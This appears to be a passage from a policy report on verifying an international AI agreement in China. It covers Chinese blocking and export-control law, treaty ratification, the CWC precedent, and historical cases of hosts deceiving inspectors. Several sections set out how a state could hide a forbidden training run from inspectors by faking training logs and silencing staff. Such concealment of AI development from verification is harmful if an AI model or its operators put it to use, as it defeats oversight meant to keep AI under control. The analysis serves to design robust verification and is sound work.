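That same April, the State Council issued a regulation against what it considers foreign states' improper use of their laws outside their own territory. The regulation lets the government issue blocking orders, which forbid people and companies to comply with a foreign state's measure. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* includes a full translation.

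Under article 6, the State Council's legal department, in practice the Justice Ministry, decides with other agencies whether a foreign measure is improper. They consider whether it violates international law, whether the foreign state has a proper connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. If the ministry announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. A Chinese company that can't avoid complying may apply for an exemption.

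Article 12 of the regulation also gives officials new powers to enter the premises of anyone they suspect of helping the foreign state, and to copy relevant files. Companies may not refuse. Chinese officials could therefore search a laboratory that secretly sent its logs to a foreign government. Article 8 lets the government deport foreigners who take part in an improper measure, or freeze their assets in China.

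The Justice Ministry first used the regulation on 15 May 2026, against the Commission's cross-border investigation of Nuctech. It said the EU had arbitrarily demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China. The ban on helping with the investigation took effect immediately. It extends to lawyers, technical staff and service providers, according to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*.

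The penalties are less clear than the ban. Article 17 allows fines, trade restrictions and limits on data transfers, but only for people who defy countermeasures or a "prohibition order". Article 13 lets the ministry issue such orders, but the ministry's May announcement cited only articles 3 and 6. On a strict reading, officials might have to send a prohibition order to someone who ignored the announcement before punishing them. However, affected Chinese companies can sue anyone who carries out a measure the regulation forbids.

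In *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, Mei (2026) thinks that enforcement against European companies with no assets in China would be largely symbolic. If so, a European law firm or software supplier would be less exposed than Nuctech's subsidiaries, whose parent is in China.

The announcement may help Chinese companies argue their case abroad, because they can now show that their government forbids them to cooperate, but it is unlikely to satisfy the Commission. Geopolitechs describes an investigation of Chinese paper exports in about 2010 and 2011, in which Chinese banks withheld loan files as confidential. The Commission replaced the missing figures with higher borrowing rates from elsewhere and concluded that the paper companies had received large subsidies, and the companies sued and lost.

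China used the regulation again on 19 August 2026, this time to block the EU's cross-border inquiries into JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that wanted to buy the German retailer Ceconomy. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports the Commerce Ministry's complaint that the EU had demanded extensive information from Chinese banks, some of it unrelated to the case.

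Other governments have had similar fights over evidence. French law prohibited giving certain commercial documents to foreign courts without permission. In 1987, the US Supreme Court held in the Aérospatiale case that American courts could order a French aircraft maker to hand over evidence despite that law. The EU has had its own blocking law against American sanctions since 1996.

In both European cases, a foreign authority was acting under its own law, without China's consent. An inspection under a treaty that China had ratified would have that consent, so it would be hard to describe as a violation of international law. The regulation recognises treaties as a way to settle overlapping claims of jurisdiction.

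The blocking regulation could still hinder inspectors. It concerns measures by a "foreign state", but the ministry has applied it to the EU, which isn't a state, so an international inspectorate can't assume it is exempt. The government could also argue that a request went beyond the treaty. A host might, for example, call a demand for a laboratory's complete training logs "broad and unnecessary". Inspectors would be wise not to seek records held in China through a laboratory's office in Singapore, because that would closely resemble the Commission's approach to Nuctech.

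### Would showing technical data need an export licence?

New export controls could also limit foreign inspectors' access to training records, which can reveal how a laboratory builds its models. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The additions cover large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comment closed on 15 November. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting the listed technologies.

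The bans would cover core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They would also cover agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Other important models would be restricted, which means their export could be licensed. If an inspection counted as an export, inspectors could get permission to examine many commercial systems but not some of the most sensitive ones.

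An inspection probably doesn't count as an export under the present wording. The catalogue is part of China's technology trade rules, which define an export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires registration when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. Showing a log to an inspector is none of these. But the ministry can add other cases by notice, so it could require registration for inspections.

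The proposed controls cover deploying a restricted model on servers overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Inspectors could therefore send test questions to a model in China with little risk of breaking the rules. If they wanted to re-run part of its training on a trusted computer in Geneva, the laboratory might need a licence to send the weights and code there. Using a trusted computer inside the Chinese data centre would avoid the need for that licence.

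China's stricter rules for dual-use items, meaning goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, would be harder to avoid. The Export Control Law of 2020 also counts it as an export when a Chinese company provides a controlled item, including technical data, to a foreign organisation or person. If the government added advanced models to the dual-use list, a foreign inspector might need a licence to read a technical file, even in Hangzhou.

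Beijing can grant approval quickly when it wants to. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, two laboratories, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The government also plans automatic licences for open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. Treaty inspections would fit easily on the list of automatic licences, although the banned technologies would need an explicit exemption.

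The Chinese government may be most protective of the models that foreign inspectors would most want to examine. Chinese authorities had talked to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

### How a treaty could open the door

A treaty could remove most of these obstacles if it gave inspectors clear rights and China changed its domestic rules to match. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires ratification of agreements whose terms conflict with Chinese laws. An agreement that let foreigners interview engineers about secret projects and take records home would very likely need ratification. The committee usually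 meets every two months, so it could ratify quickly once the Party leadership had decided.

Statements by two presidents, such as those of September 2026 on an AI dialogue, don't change Chinese law. If an AI agreement took that form, a laboratory would still need approval under the existing rules before it let inspectors see its data.

Ratification alone might leave the inspectors' rights in doubt, because the constitution doesn't say whether a treaty or an ordinary law prevails if they conflict. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits China to carrying out its treaties in good faith, but requires that doing so not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. An official who wanted to stop an inspection could cite that clause. It would be safer to write the inspectors' rights into Chinese rules as well.

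Some of the necessary changes would be easy:

| What inspectors want | Main obstacle in Chinese law | How China could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| To enter a data centre and count chips | No Chinese law gives foreigners a right of entry | A State Council regulation that requires companies to admit treaty inspectors |
| Training logs | Data Security Law, articles 31 and 36 | Standing approval for the inspectorate, and an exemption from the data-export assessment |
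| Names of staff | Personal Information Protection Law, article 41 | The same standing approval |
| Interviews | Secrecy and espionage laws | Written permission to answer, and protection from prosecution |
| Code or weights | The proposed export controls | An exemption, or examination inside the data centre |

Articles 36 and 41 already refer to treaties, and the Cyberspace Administration can amend many of the data-export rules itself. An exemption from the secrecy and espionage laws would be harder to get, because a State Council regulation ranks below those laws and can't override them. The Standing Committee would have to provide the exemption, preferably in its decision to ratify the agreement.

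China's closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors to civilian chemical plants. China signed it in January 1993. In December 1995, before ratification, the State Council issued regulations requiring companies to report data on the controlled chemicals they made, traded or used, and to submit to inspection by the ministry for the chemical industry. The Standing Committee ratified the convention in December 1996, and it entered into force the following April. International inspectors have since visited Chinese sites hundreds of times.

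The order of these steps would suit an AI agreement. China first gave a ministry the power to collect the company information it needed for its declarations, then accepted foreign inspectors who could check those declarations. Companies would similarly have to report their chips and large training runs to a Chinese agency before inspectors could compare those reports with the logs.

The convention also gives inspectors much of the protection they would need in an AI data centre. They have immunities close to those of diplomats, so the host can't arrest them or search their papers. They may bring approved equipment, examine records and interview staff, though the host's representatives may attend the interviews. A state can reject a proposed inspector in advance, but it must give those it accepts visas for repeated visits. These rules would largely prevent China from using its espionage law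 against inspectors or disrupting their work with entry bans.

The convention also lets the host protect its secrets during challenge inspections, which another member can request at short notice. Under the rules for "managed access", the host can cover equipment or log off computers, for example, but must still help inspectors answer their question. An AI laboratory might likewise hide its training methods while showing how long each group of chips had run.

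Other countries would want exceptions too. The American law that implements the same convention lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security, and it forbids inspectors to send chemical samples to laboratories abroad. If the United States asked for similar exceptions in an AI agreement, China would almost certainly want them too. Inspectors don't need to take a model's weights abroad if they can examine them on site. A right to refuse inspections would be much more damaging than a ban on removing weights, because either government could use it to hide a forbidden training run.

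Diplomatic-style immunity wouldn't protect Chinese citizens who helped inspectors. An engineer interviewed with official permission would have a good defence against a charge of illegally providing data, especially if the permission was in writing and covered secrets, but a whistleblower who contacted the inspectorate privately would not. To protect whistleblowers, China would have to make it legal for its citizens to report a hidden training run to foreigners without telling their own government, a much larger concession than letting inspectors count chips.

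## Why might rivals doubt what a Chinese host shows them?

A government that can order companies to help inspectors can also order them to deceive inspectors. Rivals may therefore doubt an inspection in China that finds no violations, even if a treaty gives the inspectors every right they need. This doubt is well founded for violations the state directs, and much less so for violations by companies acting on their own. Rivals could raise the same doubt about any host with strong secrecy laws, including the United States, though perhaps with less force.

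### How the state could hide a violation

Suppose China has agreed to a limit on training runs and its leaders then decide to break it. A ministry has a laboratory train the forbidden model in a data centre that China has not declared. The intelligence agencies can demand the laboratory's help and bind its staff to secrecy, so an engineer who talks risks detention or prison.

The government can also make false records match, because it could tell every organisation that keeps them what to write. A company that cheats alone can falsify its own training logs, but it doesn't control the power company's meter readings, the landlord's list of hardware or the customs records for imported chips. Inspectors who compare these sources therefore have a fair chance of noticing a mismatch when a company acts without the government's help.

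The remaining source of evidence is the staff. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but call the effectiveness of both unclear. Whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie.

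If 200 people know about the forbidden run, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the inspectors, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 18%. The government could lower it further by telling fewer people and choosing ones it trusts.

At the declared data centres, the inspectors would then find the right number of chips, consistent logs and engineers who answer every question, just as they would if China were keeping the agreement.

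This argument doesn't depend on evidence that Beijing means to cheat, so a host can't disprove it by behaving well during inspections. But the argument also assumes that a government can coordinate ministries, companies and hundreds of people without a mistake, and Chinese agencies don't always work together that smoothly.

### What a clean inspection changes

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a clean inspection result should reassure a rival. Before the inspection, the rival thinks China is probably complying, and considers a violation by a company acting alone as likely as one by the state. Inspectors usually catch the company but rarely catch the state. They also raise occasional false alarms, so a compliant host gets a clean result only 95% of the time.

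| | Probability before | Chance of a clean result | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 80% | 95% | 87.4% |
| Company-level violation | 10% | 30% | 3.4% |
| State-directed violation | 10% | 80% | 9.2% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the first two figures in its row, divided by the overall chance of a clean result. The products are 0.76, 0.03 and 0.08, and the overall chance is their sum, 0.87.

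A clean inspection result reduces suspicion of a company by two thirds, because a cheating company would probably have failed. It hardly reduces suspicion of the state, because a state-directed violation produces a clean result almost as often as compliance does.

This result depends mainly on the 80% in the bottom row. If inspectors were as good at catching the state as at catching a company, that figure would be 30%, and suspicion of the state would fall to 3.7%. If the state could hide a violation perfectly, so that inspectors saw what a compliant host would show them, the figure would be 95%. Suspicion of the state would then *rise* slightly, to 10.7%, because a clean inspection would make a company-level violation less likely but couldn't distinguish a state-level violation from compliance.

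More inspections help only if their results are independent. Ten independent clean results would lower suspicion of the state to about 2%. But a government can hide its forbidden run at an undeclared site during every inspection, and later visits to the declared sites would then reveal no more than the first did.

A rival that starts out deeply suspicious will stay that way even after a clean result. If it thinks a state-directed violation is 80% likely, that result only lowers its estimate to 77%. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume that Washington and Beijing won't trust each other, so their draft treaty supports each side's own efforts to check on the other.

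### How other hosts' secrets came out

Nobody can measure the 80% for China, but other secretive governments have received inspectors while they had something to hide. The Soviet Union is the closest parallel because it hid a weapons programme behind a civilian organisation. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, it built Biopreparat, a network of research institutes that supposedly did medical work.

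Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990. Internal documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show senior Soviet officials discussing how to keep up the cover story. The officials also deceived their own leader, President Mikhail Gorbachev, in a memorandum that gave him a very selective account.

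British and American experts visited four of the institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part, says in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that long negotiations over the visits had given the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that milling machines were for grinding salt.

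The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived, though without conclusive proof. They knew what to look for because Pasechnik had told them. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had helped receive the visitors, later defected too and confirmed that his side had deceived them. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but foreign inspectors never got into the military laboratories.

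In Iraq, UN inspectors had far stronger rights. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and to admit a special commission to check. Terence Taylor writes in *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* that more than four years of inspection revealed little of substance about the biological programme, despite strong suspicions.

The inspectors traced foreign sales to Iraq of about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which feeds bacteria, far more than Iraqi hospitals could have used. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive purposes, but denied putting them into weapons. On 8 August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Nine days later, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq admitted that it had filled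 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

Iraq said Kamel had hidden the information from the country's leaders. Officials then let the inspectors find a large store of documents at a chicken farm. But according to The Independent, a gardener there told an inspector that special forces had delivered them on 10 August, when Kamel was already in Jordan. The documents also described the biological work as research and included nothing about weapons, according to PBS.

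South Africa is an example of real cooperation. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and parts of a seventh, then dismantled them before accepting international inspection in 1991. Its first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) left out the weapons programme. The agency's first report didn't mention it either, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, though inspectors had noticed that the uranium accounts didn't balance.

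President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme in March 1993, after officials had destroyed most of its secret documents. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors checked his account. South Africa let them into every site they asked to see, including some it hadn't listed. The inspectors then went through thousands of operating records from the enrichment plant to see whether the uranium that went in matched what came out. Records of shutdowns and chemical losses explained most of the discrepancy, and the agency concluded that South Africa had probably declared all of its bomb-grade uranium. Even so, the agency did not include South Africa in its list of states with no sign of undeclared nuclear activity until its statement for 2010.

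The uranium accounts resemble the accounts of chip-hours that inspectors might keep in a data centre. But the South African records went back many years and described the quirks of one plant, which would have made them hard to forge. A training log is a computer file, which a government with good engineers could fake.

In both the Soviet Union and Iraq, inspectors learned the most from people who had left the country. This shows that inspections alone can miss a lot, but also that it is hard to keep a programme secret. Senior insiders talked even though both governments punished disloyalty brutally. But these cases may make concealment look harder than it is, since a programme that nobody exposed wouldn't appear among them. China's own record with foreign inspectors is a better guide to how it would behave.

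### Why an honest host might also obstruct inspectors

Iraq later had the opposite problem. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. In 2003 it began to cooperate extensively. Robert Kelley, who took part in the inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the IAEA was able to document that Iraq had no nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

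Iraq had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had no weapons to hide. American agencies were trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons, but that office also protected him. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses this case to support a general theory that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, without revealing so much that its rival gains a military advantage.

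Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state will keep the deal if

*[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − K*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most the state can get from the deal by complying, *G* is what the state gains from the new weapon compared with being caught, and *K* is what the effort costs. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the deal ends if the effort succeeds or is detected.

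As an invented example, let *S* be 20, *G* 100 and *K* 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect it at least 39% of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the detection rate must be at least 94%. An AI agreement might therefore need very good monitoring, because a large training run can take only weeks. The model also assumes that everyone learns of a successful effort immediately. But a state might keep a finished AI model secret and keep benefiting from the agreement, which would make cheating even more tempting.

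This sets a minimum for how open the host must be. There is also a maximum, beyond which the other side would learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty with the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own soil. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections, which included a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

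Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse in closed states, where the government conceals so much that almost any visit may expose another secret. In states where the press reports freely and private firms own the relevant sites, inspectors learn little that outsiders couldn't find out anyway. Compelled access could add to this problem in China. Intelligence officers may set up their own equipment on a company's premises, so a data centre could contain secrets that have nothing to do with training. If officials refused to open a room, inspectors couldn't tell whether it held a forbidden cluster or a wiretap.

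AI is hard to inspect in any country. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. AI chips meet both conditions. But Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that states that expect deception sometimes still accept agreements with intensive verification, especially when a change of leader or social unrest makes the other side's intentions less certain.

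### Do autocracies keep treaties less well?

Some rivals would distrust China simply because it is an autocracy. Political scientists have long suggested that democratic leaders have more reason than autocrats to keep promises, since voters, courts and opposition parties can punish them for breaking one.

The evidence on whether democracies keep their commitments better than other states is mixed, and little of it concerns arms control. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that non-democracies were more likely to break alliance treaties in wartime, and so were great powers of every kind. In 2004, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies were the less reliable allies, perhaps because their policies change with their governments. In a study of promises not to restrict foreign payments, Beth Simmons found that respect for the rule of law predicted compliance better than democracy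 did. Jessica Weeks has argued that one-party states can also make credible commitments if senior officials can punish their leader. Chinese officials may be less able to do that under Xi Jinping than they were before.

Democracies can also leave agreements openly. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. China could reasonably worry that an AI agreement wouldn't survive the next American election. But when a country withdraws openly, the other side at least knows that the limits no longer apply, instead of continuing to follow them while its rival secretly breaks them.

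### Could Chinese inspectors trust an American host?

The United States can also compel companies to provide access to data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government order American communications companies to help it secretly collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to many other businesses, which could include data centres, that have access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad, though police generally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages.

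These laws concern collecting data. To hide a project from inspectors, the US government would instead rely on classification and the Espionage Act, under which an engineer could go to prison for giving defence secrets to foreigners. It has kept weapons research secret before. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed American research on germ weapons, which officials called defensive and which included a model of a Soviet germ bomb. According to diplomats cited in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002), the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations under the biological weapons treaty.

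The main difference is that people in the United States have more ways to resist or expose their government. Companies can go to court before they comply. Yahoo challenged a secret surveillance order in 2007, and complied after it lost and the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Microsoft fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland from 2013 until the CLOUD Act ended the case. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the FBI dropped its request after finding another way in.

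The Russian visits to American drug plants in 1994 are a closer parallel to AI inspections. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thought inspections of private American companies came closer to being truly unannounced, whereas the Russian sites were government facilities and had clearly prepared. A company that argues with its own government about admitting inspectors is probably not following government instructions on what to show them. But it may also delay the inspectors, which a Chinese laboratory under orders from Beijing would be less able to do.

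American journalists can publish what insiders tell them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave reporters documents about surveillance under section 702 and a separate programme that collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Chinese officials have cited his disclosures ever since as evidence of American hypocrisy. The disclosures should reassure a treaty partner in one respect, because the secret came out and a court later ruled the phone programme unlawful. But by 2013 the programme had run for more than a decade, even though many people knew about it, and Snowden had to flee the country.

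Staff at American AI companies can't always speak freely either. Baker and colleagues cite reports that AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. California passed a law in 2025 to protect some whistleblowers, but it covers reports to American authorities, not to foreign inspectors. The courts are also a weaker check in secret cases. The special surveillance court rejected only 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although it had the government change many others before approving them.

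People who know both systems therefore disagree about how much the difference matters. In the earlier example, suppose that American courts, journalists and staff cut the chance of a clean result during a state-directed violation from 80% to 60%. After a clean result, a Chinese government that started with the same 10% suspicion would be left with 7%, compared with 9% for an American government looking at China. Much of the American advantage would come from leaks outside the inspection over several years, and Beijing might reasonably refuse to rely on them.

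### When an inspection finds something

Strong state control makes a clean inspection less convincing and a failed one more damaging to the host. With the same invented numbers, a failed inspection leaves a 54% chance that a company was cheating alone, a 15% chance that the state was behind the cheating and a 31% chance of a false alarm. A rival that believes no large Chinese laboratory would dare to cheat without permission might start with a 2% chance that a company is cheating alone and an 18% chance that the state is behind it. After the same failed inspection, those chances rise to 16% for the company and 40% for the state.

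Beijing would then find it hard to blame a rogue company. This gives it a good reason to police its laboratories, because rivals would hold it responsible for violations it could have stopped. But the excuse would sometimes be true. Officials in Fuzhou hid a Bitcoin mine from the central government for years, and a rival who assumed Beijing knew everything would have wrongly blamed the central government.

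Some critics doubt that an accusation would follow. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government usually avoids acting on violations in order to protect negotiations. A more hopeful analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible even in tense periods, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

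The host's own investigation could settle whether a company had acted alone only if other countries believed it. Yeltsin ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in 1992 and invited British and American observers. According to Kelly, the observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The inquiry concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper, and the observers went home deeply frustrated. A Chinese inquiry into a suspected laboratory could use much stronger evidence, since the police can demand the company's records and question its engineers. It would still persuade few rivals unless foreign inspectors could choose which records to read and which engineers to question.

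## What happened when foreign inspectors worked in China?

Foreign inspectors have worked in China since the late 1980s, with widely varying access. American audit inspectors eventually saw everything they asked for, while a World Health Organization team studying the origin of COVID-19 didn't get the raw patient data. Inspectors generally got more access when Chinese companies stood to lose something valuable from a refusal, and less when the findings could have embarrassed the government.

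### Audits of companies listed in New York

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. To do this, it needs the auditors' working papers, which record how they checked a company's accounts. China refused access for more than a decade, according to the law firm Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022). Its main justification was secrecy. Under rules from 2009, auditors had to keep their working papers in China, and Chinese regulators were to lead any on-site inspection.

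Pressure on the auditors achieved little. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting networks for withholding audit papers. The firms said Chinese law forbade them to hand the papers over. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, but regular inspections still didn't start.

Congress then threatened the listed companies instead. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain listed in New York, admitted that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December, required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The PCAOB first found in 2021 that China and Hong Kong were preventing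 full inspections. More than 200 companies based in China faced removal from American exchanges, according to Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022).

In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping the rule that Chinese officials must lead inspections. It also began helping with document requests in three investigations the PCAOB had opened in March. On 26 August the regulator and China's finance ministry signed a protocol with the PCAOB. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said the protocol had "no loopholes and no exceptions", according to Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’*.

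PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists what the protocol had to guarantee. The inspectors would choose firms and audits without consulting Chinese officials. They would see complete, unredacted working papers and keep copies where necessary. They could also question anyone who had worked on the audits.

More than 30 PCAOB staff tested these promises in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. They picked two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, and reviewed eight audits. They chose types of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They added three of the eight late, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. Late additions are a good test because the host has less time to prepare the files. Chinese officials met both deadlines for transferring documents and produced every witness. On 15 December the PCAOB declared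 that it had complete access.

The PCAOB was judging its own success, but its later findings support the claim. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. The rate for all the audits it inspected worldwide that year was about 40%. Eight audits are too few for a fair comparison, but any attempt to clean up the files beforehand had failed to hide serious deficiencies. That November the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Most of this was for two PwC firms where over 1,000 staff had shared answers to training tests. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm, partly over its work for Luckin, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

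China had also reduced what it could lose from inspections. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-controlled companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They were among the companies whose files Beijing was most likely to consider secret. The PCAOB could still ask for their past audits, but not for future ones. The companies cited the cost of the listing.

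The arrangement has lasted, although American officials trust it less than they did. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into unproven suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October the new PCAOB chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) adds that the American side insisted that it had not lowered its standards in China and that continued full access was the key to cooperation.

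Some of the doubts are about the inspectors. *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that the PCAOB may be under pressure to "turn a blind eye" to the largest audit firms, wherever they are. Inspectors whose own government wants fewer findings could report clean results even with full access.

### Chemical plants

China has received more inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention than any other member. It had received 701 by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, according to a November 2025 white paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the convention set up, carries out the inspections. Members declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and the OPCW visits a sample of them.

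China seems to have given inspectors the access it promised at these plants. Its pandemic rules kept out most foreigners in 2022, but it still accepted 15 industry inspections that year, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). The report also states that all the inspections confirmed China's compliance. Outsiders can't check this directly because the OPCW keeps individual inspection reports confidential. But if inspectors had found a serious violation, other members would probably have learned of it, and none of them has publicly cited one.

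Inspectors visit only a small sample of China's plants each year. China had 1,390 plant sites open to inspection, about 28% of the world total. The cumulative number of industry inspections there rose from 475 in April 2023 to 508 at the end of 2024, or about 20 a year. At that rate, inspectors would need about 70 years to visit every site once, though they return to the riskier plants more often. The convention limits visits to the two lower-risk categories of plant to 20 a year in any one country, and China reached that limit in 2016.

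China wants some of the inspections because they put pressure on Japan to finish destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War. By April 2023, 146 of the 621 inspections in China had dealt with these weapons.

In April 2024 the U.S. State Department said in its *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) that the United States couldn't certify that China was meeting its obligations. It said scientists at a Chinese military institute had shown interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl, and that other organisations had done military research on toxins. China replied that it did not use fentanyl in law enforcement. It also signed a statement with Iran, Russia and Syria saying the convention lets members choose their own law enforcement methods.

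"Cannot certify" is weaker than "in non-compliance", which the same report uses for Iran, Russia, Syria and Burma. Press accounts sometimes blur the difference. The Washington Times (2025), for example, wrote of the following year's report that China "appears to be violating" the convention. The United States raised the matter again at the OPCW in November 2024, according to the U.S. State Department (2025). U.S. public claims have become milder since 2003, when, according to Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, the United States alleged that China had an "advanced" research programme on chemical weapons.

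This dispute is about the purpose of military research, so visits to civilian plants can't settle it. A short-notice challenge inspection could reach a military site, but no member requested one in 2024, according to OPCW (2025), and none is known to have done so since the convention took effect in 1997. The State Department prefers to try diplomacy first. China has therefore never had to decide whether to admit foreigners to a suspect military laboratory.

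The routine inspections do show that a large Chinese bureaucracy can handle foreign inspectors year after year. Seventeen government bodies coordinate the work through a joint meeting, and provinces with chemical plants have their own offices for it. The national office is in the industry ministry, which also supervises the businesses that run data centres, so some officials who might have to host AI inspectors already have colleagues who host chemical inspectors.

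### Nuclear sites

China accepts nuclear inspectors only at sites it has chosen to offer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which are checks that none of it goes into bombs. The treaty doesn't require this of the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including China, but all five have made "voluntary offers" to accept some safeguards.

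China's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1989. China gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, from which it can later remove any facility, and the agency picks which ones to inspect. China has around 60 power reactors, but the IAEA has usually inspected only a handful of sites, such as one power reactor, one research reactor and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi. The agency has little reason to spend more on inspections, because China is legally allowed to make nuclear weapons.

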